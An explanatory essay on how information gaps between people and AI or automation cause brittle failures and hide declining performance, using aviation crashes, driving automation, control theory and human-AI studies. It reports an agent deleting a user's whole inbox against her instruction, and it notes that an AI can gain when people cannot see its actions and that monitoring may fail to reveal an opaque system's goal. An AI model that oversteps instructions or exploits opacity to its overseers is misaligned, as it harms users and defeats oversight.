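# How information asymmetry between people and AI systems causes brittle behaviour and hides declining performance

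## What information asymmetry means in a system of people and AI

Information asymmetry occurs when two parties to a shared task have different information and the difference affects what they should do. Economists developed the idea to explain markets in which sellers know more than buyers. It applies just as well to a person working with an AI system, where each often has information the other lacks.

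A driver using a navigation app is an everyday example of information asymmetry. The app collects reports from other drivers, so it can detect a traffic jam too far ahead for the driver to see, while the driver can see smoke. The smoke mattered more in December 2017, when wildfires burned across Southern California. The television station KARE 11 explained that Waze responded to gridlock by sending people to quieter streets, even where the streets were quiet because everyone had fled the fire. The Los Angeles police told motorists to be careful with such apps near the flames, and Waze marked about 150 road segments as closed, Carrier Management (2017) reported. The routing rule worked as its designers intended, since an empty street is normally a good one to take.

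*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "information asymmetry" for cases where parties hold different levels of information relevant to something they do together. The smoke is part of an asymmetry between the driver and the app, but the driver's taste in music is not. A relevant fact that one party holds and the other cannot observe is private information, whether or not anyone means to keep it private. Saying that a machine "knows" a fact means only that the fact is in the data from which the machine computes its output, and implies nothing about minds. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "understands" to refer only to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces.

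### The joint system, and two words for how it goes wrong

The driver and the app make up a joint system: people and an AI (or simpler automation) doing a task together, judged by their combined result. Researchers more often use the term "human–AI team", which has stricter definitions. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) cites one from a literature review that requires the AI to act as a team member, with capabilities that complement the human's, but questions how that wording would distinguish a teammate from a tool. The term "joint system" avoids this problem. Nobody thinks of Waze as a teammate, but the term still covers the driver and the app because using them together can lead the driver into the fire.

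A joint system is brittle if it performs well within expected conditions and fails abruptly just outside them. David Woods, a researcher in resilience engineering (the study of how organisations cope with surprise), similarly describes brittleness in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* as a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge a system's boundaries. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, which the blog post *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains as a system's ability to change itself in the face of something new, often because the people inside it improvise. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives a technical example of brittleness in Q-learning, a training method that in its basic form fills in a lookup table of situations. If a situation never came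 up in training, the table has no useful entry for it, however much it resembles the ones that did.

Masked degradation happens when one part of a joint system gets worse but the results people watch do not. If a translation program gets worse but an editor spends an extra hour correcting its drafts, the published text stays as good as before.

### What a party may not know

In the wildfire case, the missing information is about the situation itself. The driver does not know about the jam, and the app has no data on the fire. Such gaps are the easiest to picture and often the easiest to close, since one timely message would be enough.

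A party may also be right about the road but wrong about its partner. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in which a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, in hands-free mode, ran into a stationary vehicle at highway speed. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains that such a system steers and controls the speed, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road and spotting hazards. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away, and the NTSB found that over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. Plausibly, the drivers did not know that the car might not stop for a stationary vehicle. This is uncertain because one of them was intoxicated and using a phone, and a person in that state can know the limit and still not act on it.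 The car, in turn, lacked information about the driver's state, because Ford's driver-monitoring system, which exists to detect distraction, failed to register glances away from the road.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that gaps in knowledge about a partner are wider when people work with AI than when they work with colleagues. People find an AI system's unexpected failures harder to interpret because it lacks a colleague's reputation, role and accountability to others.

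A person and an AI system can also differ in what they know about which instructions are in force. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent (a program that ran on her own computer and acted on her behalf) to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the record of a session to make room, and the condensed record no longer contained her instruction. According to Fortune (2026), the agent deleted her entire inbox; the programmer Simon Willison reproduces her own account, along with the messages in which she told it to stop. Yue didn't know that the agent had lost her instruction, and weeks of trouble-free trials had given her good reason to think it still held.

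Instructions can also become outdated. Lindley and colleagues observe that in long projects with agents, goals and plans persist in shared files while their significance for the work changes. An agent that can read the whole plan may have no way of knowing that the team has moved on from it.

People may equally lack information about an AI system's goals. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, imagines a trading system that its owners train to maximise risk-adjusted returns, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Holding long-dated bonds paid off throughout that period, so the system may simply learn to hold them. Both goals lead to the same trades until rates start to rise, so until then the owners cannot tell from their returns which goal the system has learned.

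Finally, a party may not know how well the pair is doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI tools. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their completion time by 20%. According to the summary that Willison quotes, it had increased their time by 19%. These figures date from February to June 2025 and are a poor guide to current tools. METR (2026) considers even its own follow-up experiment unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if it means working without AI. Their absence probably makes the speed-up look smaller than it is. The original trial is still good evidence that experienced people, working on their own projects, mistook a slowdown for a speed-up.

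On the AI's side, this gap comes partly from training. Chen and colleagues point out that common methods fit a score $r(x, y)$ to people's judgments of a single output $y$ for a single input $x$. But the success of the person and the AI together depends on something more like $r(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})$, where $a_t^{H}$ and $a_t^{AI}$ are their actions at step $t$ and $\tau_{<t}$ is their earlier interaction. The first formula leaves out the person's action and the history. A coding assistant may therefore learn which suggestions developers accept without ever being trained on the outcome that matters, which is whether it and the developer produced correct and maintainable code.

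### Gaps that nobody wants and gaps that pay

Most of these gaps are unintentional. For example, a navigation app has data on traffic but not on smoke, a summary leaves out a sentence, or nobody writes down that the plan has changed. Hammond and colleagues attribute such cases to constraints on exchange (too much to convey, or too little time) and note that they cause failures even among parties who share a goal. Private information can also be useful, since a partner may be worth having because they know something different.

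Other gaps last because somebody gains from them. The standard example is the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose half the cars are good, worth \$10,000 to a buyer and \$8,000 to the owner, and half are bad, worth \$4,000 to a buyer and \$3,000 to the owner. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, \$7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market. Once buyers realise this, the price drops to \$4,000 or less. No good cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The owner of a good car would gladly reveal its condition, but as Hammond and colleagues stress, the buyer cannot simply trust the report, because the owner of a bad car has an incentive to make the same claim.

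Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, recreated this market with AI tools in place of cars. Participants made decisions such as whether a hotel review was deceptive, and could delegate each one to an AI system from a pool that included bad ones. With no information about quality, they delegated too rarely when bad systems were scarce and too often when bad systems were common. Accuracy scores helped them avoid the bad systems. But in a pool with many bad systems and complete information about all of them, participants still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. The experiment therefore supports disclosure but also shows that its benefits are limited. The paper notes that outside the laboratory, AI providers have the same incentive as used-car dealers to show flattering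 figures and hide the rest. An AI system can itself come to benefit when people cannot see what it is doing.

### When telling does not help

Every remedy so far assumes that people can understand a fact once it is disclosed to them. Brunnermeier doubts that this holds for AI. He uses "asymmetric information" only for cases where one party knows more but both share the same picture of the world. Two bond traders who have seen different data may disagree about whether the next interest-rate move will be a rise, but each knows what the other means by a rise. In what he calls "asymmetric understanding", the parties lack this shared picture. One party can anticipate how the other will respond, while the other keeps misreading the first, even with its best model of how the first behaves.

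His definition makes understanding relative to a question. A representation $M$ counts as understanding if further correct detail would not change its answer: for every correct refinement $M'$ and every intervention $i$ that the question covers,

$$\lVert a(M, i) - a(M', i) \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the answer and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one of them meets this standard for the other's responses and the other does not meet it in return.

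Society can meet this standard without knowing how something works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists explained its mechanism only in 1971. The explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it, so by this definition society already understood aspirin well enough. Doctors could rely on aspirin's record because its effects are stable and it does not adapt to the people studying it. An AI agent might adapt to them, and then a record of its past behaviour would no longer substitute for knowing the rule that produced it.

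Brunnermeier's main illustration is the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators could see every fact about the position on the board, but they took the program's thirty-seventh move for a mistake because they had no way to see why it was good. Audits and monitoring do little to close such a gap, because they supply more observations to people who cannot interpret the ones they already have. An engineer can record every internal value of the imagined trading system and still be unable to tell whether it pursues returns or long-dated bonds. Asking the system does not settle the question either, because its explanation comes from the same opaque process.

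It is unclear how common this is. Brunnermeier offers it as a speculative scenario worth preparing for, and in his own example the asymmetry disappeared once the commentators had worked out the logic of the move. Most of the failures described above were also simpler, and "that street is on fire" or "your instruction is gone" would have been enough. Information can also be within people's understanding but take too long to work out during a task, which can leave them no better off than if it were beyond them. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people played a game alongside an AI agent, and 13 of them reported that knowing its strengths and weaknesses helped them divide the work. For instance, the agent could avoid weapon damage, so they had it identify the weapons. But most participants found the two formulas behind its priorities too complex to be useful during play, even though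 the formulas involved nothing beyond human concepts.

### One gap, two harms

Information gaps between people and AI systems do harm by making the joint system fail abruptly or by letting it decline without anyone noticing, and a single missing fact can cause both.

Waymo's driverless taxis are a real example of the first. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask staff for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

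Invented figures can show the effect of a slow decline. Suppose the staff can answer 1,000 requests an hour and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the staff as one very fast server, the average time to an answer is $1/(1000 - \lambda)$ hours, where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per hour. At 500 requests an hour, that is about 7 seconds. Then a fault in the cars' software makes them ask more and more often, until requests reach 900 an hour and the average wait is 36 seconds. Every car still gets its answer, and a manager who watches completed trips sees nothing wrong. But the margin (the capacity left before the staff can no longer cope) has shrunk from 500 requests an hour to 100. At 990 requests the wait is six minutes, and at 1,000 the queue grows without limit. Before the fault developed, a power cut that brought 100 more requests an hour would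 have added about two seconds to the average wait. The same power cut now brings requests to 1,000 an hour and stops the fleet.

The manager never knew the number of requests. While some margin was left, this ignorance hid the decline, and once the margin was gone, it made the failure look sudden. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for each change as it comes, so the operator sees no trend until the plant is already beyond control. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) reproduces the passage.

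## How automatic control hides a growing fault until handover

The corrections Bainbridge described are the normal work of a feedback controller, the kind of device used in central heating, cruise control and autopilots. The controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, which engineers call the error. If the target is 20 °C and the room cools to 19 °C, a thermostat turns the boiler up.

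Now suppose the loft insulation slowly rots. The boiler burns a bit more gas each week to keep the room at 20 °C, so someone sitting in the room cannot tell that anything is wrong until a cold night, when the boiler runs at full power and the room still goes cold. The thermometer gave no earlier sign of the fault because the controller held the temperature steady, but the gas meter showed the trend all winter.

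### A fault that grows by one unit a minute

A little algebra shows how well this hides a fault. Let $d$ be a disturbance, such as the pull of ice on one wing, that starts at zero and grows at $r = 1$ unit a minute. Let $u$ be the controller's effort against it. The error $e$ is whatever is left when the two are added, and the controller changes its effort in the opposite direction to the error, at a rate proportional to it:

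$$e = d + u, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -Ke, \qquad K = 20 \text{ per minute}.$$

Together these give $de/dt = r - Ke$. If the error starts at zero, the solution is

$$e(t) = \frac{r}{K}\bigl(1 - \exp(-Kt)\bigr).$$

The exponential term becomes negligible within about ten seconds, after which the error stays at $r/K = 0.05$. The effort has to grow as fast as the disturbance, by one unit every minute. Suppose the controller disengages when its effort reaches its maximum of 10 units.

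| Time | Disturbance | Size of effort | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 minutes | 6 | 5.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 9.95 | 0.05 |
| Just after disengagement | 10.05 | 0 | 10.05 |

A person watching the error sees the same 0.05 in the first minute and in the tenth, because the error depends on how fast the fault is growing, not on how large it has become. If the fault stopped growing after nine minutes, the error would drop to zero, but the controller would still be applying nine units of effort to hold it there. Better controllers hide the fault more. With $K = 200$, the error would be 0.005.

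The disengagement causes the entire jump in the last row, since the fault never sped up. If the controller stayed on at full effort, the error would start to grow by one unit a minute, and the person would have some time to notice and respond. When the controller disengages, the person faces ten minutes' worth of imbalance at once, about 200 times the error visible a moment earlier.

The controller holds the missing information throughout. Its effort differs in size from the disturbance by only 0.05, so anyone who can read the effort can tell how large the fault is. An alarm set to sound at an error of 0.1 would not sound until the effort reached its limit. An alarm at 60% of the effort limit would sound just after six minutes and give about four minutes' notice. The notice is generally about $4/r$ minutes, so a fault that grows four times as fast leaves one minute. Very fast faults show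 up in the error anyway (at $r = 60$ it climbs to nearly 3), so feedback control hides slow faults best.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the automatic system should also monitor its variables for unusual movements, and that it should fail obviously. She advised designers against copying the human ability to degrade gracefully, because a gradual decline makes it harder to monitor for failure. A controller that disengages at its limit does fail obviously, but by then the person, who may have lost some skill at manual control, must deal with the whole imbalance. The obvious sign therefore has to come while the controller still has some margin.

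### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997, a Comair Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engined turboprop flying from the Cincinnati area to Detroit, rolled over during its approach and crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

The wings were clean when the descent began, but between 7,000 and 4,000 feet they probably picked up a thin, rough layer of ice, which the pilots may have been unable to see. Such ice makes a wing stall (lose much of its lift) at a higher speed and a smaller angle to the oncoming air. The EMB-120's clean wing stalled at 18°, and its stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at 10°. In wind-tunnel tests, a wing section with thin, rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5° or 6°, before the stick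 shaker would have come on.

The pilots had not switched on the inflatable rubber boots that break ice off the wings. Comair's manual recommended waiting until about half an inch of ice had built up. According to *Comair Flight 3272, N265CA*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the industry feared "ice bridging", in which boots that inflate too early push thin ice into a shell they can no longer reach. Nine months before the crash, after six earlier icing incidents with the type, Embraer had revised its manual to call for the boots at the first sign of ice. Comair considered the new procedure potentially unsafe and did not adopt it.

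Air traffic control told the crew to slow to 150 knots and then to turn left. The autopilot steered the aircraft but did not control engine power, so the pilots had to maintain speed. As the speed fell, the autopilot held 4,000 feet by raising the nose. About 14 seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the left bank passed 20° and the aircraft was rolling faster than the turn required, so the autopilot began turning the control wheel to the right. The left bank kept steepening as the wheel moved further right. At 45° of bank the autopilot disconnected, as designed, because its sensors become less accurate at extreme attitudes. That released the wheel, which swung from about 18° right to about 19° left. In less than two seconds, the left bank increased from about 45° to about 140°, which is nearly upside down.

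For about 15 seconds, the crew could see the wheel turning one way while the aircraft banked the other. But until about eight seconds before the upset, the wheel had moved no more than 10° and the bank had not exceeded 30°, only slightly more than the 25° or so that the autopilot could command in a normal turn. Then the captain pointed out the low speed, and both pilots were focused on engine power.

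No warning sounded when the bank went beyond what the autopilot could command. A separate bank-angle alert came on only at 50°, after the autopilot had disengaged at 45°. AlliedSignal, which made the alert, had originally set it at 40°, but said the FAA required the higher figure because it expected too many nuisance warnings during training manoeuvres.

In simulator tests, reducing the wing's angle to the air at any point before the autopilot disconnected would have prevented the loss of control. The pilots responded within a second of the disconnection, which was too late. The NTSB concluded that if they had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the turn and acted in time. If they had rested a hand lightly on the wheel with the autopilot engaged, they might have felt the wheel move, but the autopilot would still have absorbed the force.

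That conclusion is a judgment about what might have happened. The closest thing to a test of it is Westair flight 7233, which was also an EMB-120. Its pilots felt the aircraft shudder in ice and disconnected the autopilot themselves. The aircraft rolled back and forth several times and dropped 600 feet below its altitude, but they recovered. They had also switched on their de-icing boots, so disconnecting the autopilot may not fully explain the recovery.

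Unlike in the control model, the autopilot on Comair 3272 disconnected because of the bank angle, not because it had reached the limit of the correction it could apply, and the error was visible for several seconds beforehand. The NTSB mainly attributed the accident to the FAA's icing standards and the lack of adequate minimum speeds, rather than to masking, and listed the crew's decision to fly slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted as a contributing factor. Investigators found no sign that the autopilot had malfunctioned. It countered the roll and disconnected at 45° as designed, but the disconnection made the steep bank unrecoverable.

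### Signs on display that nobody noticed

In January 2006, a Saab 340 was climbing through 11,500 feet toward Los Angeles when ice built up on its wings. The autopilot slowly raised the nose, and the speed fell. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Chilling Effects* (2006) reports the NTSB's view that the change was probably too gradual for the crew to detect. The aircraft dropped to about 6,500 feet before they regained control, and it landed with nobody hurt. An autopilot corrects errors only in the quantities it controls. This one was not controlling speed, so the effect of the ice showed on the airspeed indicator, where the crew could have seen it.

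Two automatic controllers compensated for the same fault on Sriwijaya Air 182, a Boeing 737 that crashed into the Java Sea on 9 January 2021. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* (2022) reproduces long extracts from the final report by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators. During the climb, the autothrottle (which sets engine power) had to reduce thrust, but friction in the mechanism stopped the right thrust lever from moving, so the autothrottle pulled the left lever back further than normal. Speed and climb rate stayed close to the values the pilots had most likely selected, while the difference in thrust between the engines grew.

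Uneven thrust pulls an aircraft to one side, and the autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the right. A minute after the left lever began to move, the wheel was about 19° to the right and the aircraft was still in its intended right turn. Eight seconds later the wings were level, and six seconds after that the aircraft was banking 7° to the left. The bank-angle alert sounded at 37° left, according to Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash*. The captain disconnected the autopilot two seconds later, AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* reports.

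Simply showing people the controller's effort can be risky, because they may mistake it for the fault. The KNKT thinks that the sight of the wheel, which the autopilot had turned to the right, may then have led the pilot to assume that the aircraft was rolling too far right and to make an input that worsened the left bank.

The aircraft had a version of the effort alarm from the control model. A monitor was supposed to disengage the autothrottle when thrust was uneven and the spoilers (wing panels that help the aircraft roll) had moved at least 2.5°. Boeing calculated that the spoilers had already moved 3.7° 30 seconds before the autothrottle disengaged. The investigators could not establish why the monitor acted late, but thought the computer might have received too low a reading of the spoiler's position.

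There was also plenty of evidence on the ground. Crews had reported 65 problems with the autothrottle since 2013, and engineers most often responded by cleaning the connectors. Recorded data showed that the thrust levers had split seven times before, and none of the pilots interviewed had noticed until something else drew their attention. In March 2020, one of those splits made the aircraft deviate from its path, and the crew recovered but did not report it.

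The KNKT nevertheless held that the pilots had enough time to notice what was happening, and pilots who flew the same scenario in a simulator recognised the deviation. The crew could have seen the fault from the lever positions, engine gauges and attitude display in front of them, so it was not strictly private information. But the quantities they had set the automation to hold looked right, so they had little reason to look at anything else.

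### The argument over flying by hand in ice

The NTSB's preferred remedy was for pilots to fly by hand. A pilot flying by hand also cancels the disturbance, so the flight path looks just as steady, but the pilot feels the effort in their arms. The board first urged this for the ATR 42 and ATR 72, after an ATR 72 crashed in ice near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994. The FAA agreed to a ban for those types, with exceptions for modified aircraft or crews with alternative procedures and training. After Comair 3272, the board wanted pilots of all turboprop airliners to disengage the autopilot whenever they switched on the anti-ice systems. In a companion recommendation, it asked the FAA to check that manuals included this instruction.

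AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing*, a 2009 trade-press article, counted five notable accidents, with 162 deaths in total, in which the autopilot had suddenly disengaged in ice. The FAA had still not made the recommendation a general rule, though in 2006 it had banned autopilot use in icing on one more type, the single-engined Cessna Caravan.

The two agencies agreed on the mechanism. An FAA advisory circular quoted by AIN explains that an autopilot can mask the effects of ice, run out of power to hold the controls, and disconnect abruptly. It suggests that pilots consider disengaging the autopilot from time to time or, if they are too busy, watch closely for abnormal trim or attitude. An airline pilot told AIN that a strict ban might backfire because flying in ice can involve an extremely high workload, which an autopilot is meant to reduce.

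The NTSB's report on Comair gives this objection some support. The investigators considered a gentler autopilot mode that halves the bank angle, but doubted it would be enough, partly because pilots would have to press a button again during an already busy approach. Flying the whole approach by hand is much more work than that. By 2006, after the Saab upset, the board had added an exception for "intermittent periods of high workload". The exception is sensible, but it weakens the rule where it may matter most. In their last two minutes of normal flight, the Comair pilots received a descent clearance, two new headings and a speed reduction that the controller repeated. A crew in that position could reasonably have claimed the exception.

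A warning at the right moment would avoid this trade-off. The NTSB also recommended an alert for any bank steeper than the autopilot can command, and AlliedSignal thought it would be relatively simple to make its bank alert sound at 30° or 35° whenever the autopilot was on. The NTSB had earlier asked the FAA to require bank warnings on existing Boeing 747s, after a 747 cargo flight in 1991 rolled so slowly on autopilot that the crew noticed only when the plane was in a steep bank. The plane rolled past 90° and lost about 10,000 feet. The FAA had refused, replying that such events were rarer than its design goal of one per 100,000 flight hours. That goal assumed that pilots would monitor their instruments, but the NTSB's report notes that long experience with a reliable autopilot can make pilots monitor it less.

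The two positions have since moved close together. *Flying in Icing Conditions?*, an NTSB safety alert that includes an investigation from 2023, advises pilots to use the autopilot only as their manuals direct, which may mean disconnecting it periodically. It does not call for a general ban. When pilots can use the autopilot therefore depends on the aircraft. The manual for the Cessna 208B Caravan requires pilots to disconnect the autopilot every ten minutes in ice and to stay above 130 knots.

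A rule of this kind works only if pilots follow it. In August 2021, a Cessna 208B with nine people on board flew into ice near Fairbanks, Alaska. The pilot did not make the ten-minute checks, and the speed fell below 100 knots. According to the NTSB's *Provide Graphical Forecast of Potential Supercooled Large Droplet Icing Conditions in Alaska* (2022), the autopilot suddenly disengaged and the aircraft went into a steep spiral. It fell from more than 10,000 feet to about 3,100 before the pilot regained control, and nobody was injured.

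The interval between checks also matters. In the control model, a check every ten minutes would let the hidden imbalance reach almost the full 10 units, so the check would cause nearly the same jolt as a disengagement. A check every two minutes would first reveal the imbalance at 2 units. Real ice does not build up at a known rate, so choosing a fixed interval is partly a guess about the worst case.

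### Automation surprises

Woods and Nadine Sarter, who studied pilots' difficulties with cockpit computers, used the term "automation surprise" for cases in which automation does something that its users did not expect. In their account, surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide. The automation can act without an immediately preceding instruction from a person, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. (This is feedback to people, as opposed to the feedback inside the controller.)

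Comair 3272 clearly meets the first and third conditions. Nobody commanded the autopilot to turn the wheel against the bank or to disconnect, and the main sign of its correction was a gradual turn of the wheel, which had reached only about 18° when the autopilot disconnected. The second condition is harder to establish because the pilots died, but they may well have expected the stick shaker to come on before the wing stalled.

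The argument over icing was largely about which of these conditions to remove. Flying by hand removes the first but increases the crew's workload. Training addresses the second, though it cannot help a crew see ice that is invisible from the cockpit. An earlier alert, or a display of how much margin the autopilot has left, strengthens the feedback and lets the crew keep the autopilot on.

### How far this applies to learned models

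An AI system that works in a loop can behave much like the controller above. Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests after each change and tries again until they pass, up to ten times. As the code becomes more tangled, the usual number of attempts rises from two to nine, but the developer sees passing tests every time. Then one change would take eleven attempts, so the agent stops after ten, and the developer has to take over an unfinished change in code that has become hard to follow. The number of attempts is the effort $u$, and an alert at six would have revealed the trend. The Saab's lesson also applies, because the agent corrects only the errors that the tests measure, and the code can get worse in every other respect while they pass.

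A language model that answers a question once, with nothing to check the answer, has no such loop. It does not measure the difference between its answer and the truth, so it cannot correct the error. If its information goes out of date, the resulting errors reach the reader in full and stay hidden only if the reader fails to recognise them.

Effort is also harder to measure in a learned model than in an autopilot, where it is a force or a wheel angle with a known limit. A standard language model does roughly the same computation per word on an easy question as on one far beyond its ability. Models that reason at length before answering tend to write more on harder problems, so length is closer to a measure of effort. But nobody knows in advance at what length such a model will start to fail, so there is no obvious equivalent to an alarm at 60% of the limit.

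Handover also differs between autopilots and language models. The Comair autopilot disconnected at a fixed angle and sounded a chime, which told the pilots something was wrong. A language model can keep producing fluent text well outside the range in which it is reliable, so the person may never get such a warning. Its failures also need not build up gradually. It can answer one question correctly and an almost identical one incorrectly, and an alarm that depends on a trend won't detect that.

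## When people hold facts that the AI lacks

An AI system can work as designed and still give dangerous advice because it lacks a decisive fact. Suppose a county uses a model to judge which slopes above its roads might slide after heavy rain. The model takes in rainfall, soil type and steepness. An inspector standing under one of the slopes can see a fresh crack across it, but the model has no data on cracks. It rates the slope as safe, as it would any slope with the same inputs.

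### Why the stated confidence does not fall

The model computes its confidence from the same input as its answer, so a fact missing from one is missing from the other. Let $x$ stand for the rainfall, soil and steepness, and $z$ for whether the slope has a crack. The best a model can do with $x$ alone is to average over slopes with and without cracks:

$$P(\text{slide} \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(\text{slide} \mid x, z).$$

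Suppose 4% of the slopes rated safe have a crack, and 80% of those slide, compared with about 1.9% of the rest. The average is 5%, so the model reports a 5% risk for every slope rated safe. An auditor who compares a year of ratings with the slides that happened will find that figure accurate, even though the risk for a slope with a crack is 16 times as high.

Now an earthquake cracks more of the hillsides, including 20% of the slopes rated safe. The average risk across all slopes rated safe rises to 17.5%, but the model still reports 5% because rainfall, soil and steepness are the same as before. Its confidence would fall only if the cracks affected its input, for instance through a tilt sensor.

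A better model of the same kind would not help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence about a question into cues that an AI system can access and cues that it cannot, such as some physical observations made on the spot. In this framework, an AI becomes more capable by gathering more of the accessible cues, so it still lacks the others. Designers can have the system ask the inspector about cracks, but that works only for facts they thought of in advance. A language model might add that cracks would matter, but without information about this slope, it would give the same caveat whether or not there is a crack.

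### What the inspector's fact is worth

The value of a piece of private information is the expected payoff of the best decision with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it. If $a$ is the AI's advice, $d$ the decision, $\omega$ the outcome and $S$ the payoff, the value of $z$ is

$$V(z) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{d}\, \mathbb{E}[S(d,\omega) \mid a, z]\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{d}\, \mathbb{E}[S(d,\omega) \mid a]\Bigr].$$

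This is never negative, because someone who makes the best possible decision can always ignore the extra fact.

Suppose a slide onto an open road costs 100, and closing the road costs 20 and prevents the whole loss. If the county has only the safe rating, it should leave the road open, since the expected loss of 5 is less than the 20 it costs to close it. With an inspector's report, the county can close only the roads under the 4% of slopes that have cracks, which costs an average of $0.04 \times 20 = 0.8$ per slope. Slides on the other slopes add $0.96 \times 1.875 = 1.8$. The expected loss falls from 5 to 2.6, so the inspector's information is worth 2.4 per slope.

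| | Ordinary year | After the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes with a safe rating that have a crack | 4% | 20% |
| Expected loss if nobody looks | 5 | 17.5 |
| Expected loss if an inspector looks | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Value of looking | 2.4 | 12 |

In an ordinary year, 96 out of 100 visits find nothing, so the visits are an obvious place to save money. If the county cancels them, its losses rise by 2.4 per slope, and in a small district it may not notice the increase for some time. It also becomes brittle, because it would now lose 17.5 per slope in the same earthquake instead of 5.5.

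The gain also disappears if inspectors keep visiting but stop looking for cracks because the rating is nearly always right. Advice can affect what people consider even when they are free to disagree with it. Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton studied this in the 1990s with flight-planning software that could propose a route. Some proposals were poor because the software's model of the situation was incomplete. Aviation professionals who saw a poor proposal early were more likely to choose a poor plan than those who had the same tools but no proposal. This suggests that inspectors should write down what they see before they read the rating, although they could still discount their notes afterwards.

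### Information that people have but do not use

People can have a fact and still decide as they would have without it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure how much value goes unused. The method is based on the idea that any information a person uses must show up in their decisions. For example, if inspectors pay attention to cracks, they will close the roads under cracked slopes, so an analyst who already knows which roads they closed will learn little more from a list of cracks. The list will add a lot if the inspectors ignore cracks.

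Let $R(\cdot)$ be the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has the information in the brackets. The unused value of a signal $V$, given someone's decisions $D$, is then

$$R(D \cup V) - R(D).$$

The formula also gives the value that people could add to the AI if $D$ is the AI's predictions and $V$ is the person's judgments.

Guo and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays. They trained five image models to predict the results of two blood tests, and compared the predictions with radiologists' written reports. For every model, the predictions and the reports each contained information the other lacked, which supports the idea that both sides have something to contribute. The comparison doesn't show why the models missed what the reports contained. A model may have lacked a fact, or may have failed to extract it from an image that showed it.

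People also overlook information that they can see. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, before and after seeing the prediction of a model that was right about 65% of the time. A flickering face was the cue that the model used best and people used worst. Participants used it somewhat better after seeing the prediction, but still missed much of its value.

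The later paper roughly estimates the overall loss. People's own judgments captured about 15% of the available information value, and the model's predictions captured about 65%. After people saw those predictions, their judgments captured only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone captured.

The 2025 paper also tested whether a better explanation would help, this time when the AI had facts that people lacked. In an online experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altering their scale. One AI system used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the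 first system's input to make the two about equally accurate.

The system with the extra information reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other, a small difference with overlapping uncertainty ranges. When the display highlighted the features that supplied information missing from people's own guesses, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. A standard explanation, which listed how much each feature had moved the AI's estimate, did no better than no explanation. The result favours telling people which parts of a piece of advice are new to them. But the researchers had built the missing information into the task, and they leave open how well the method works when a person and an AI each have facts the other lacks.

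### Counting the same evidence twice

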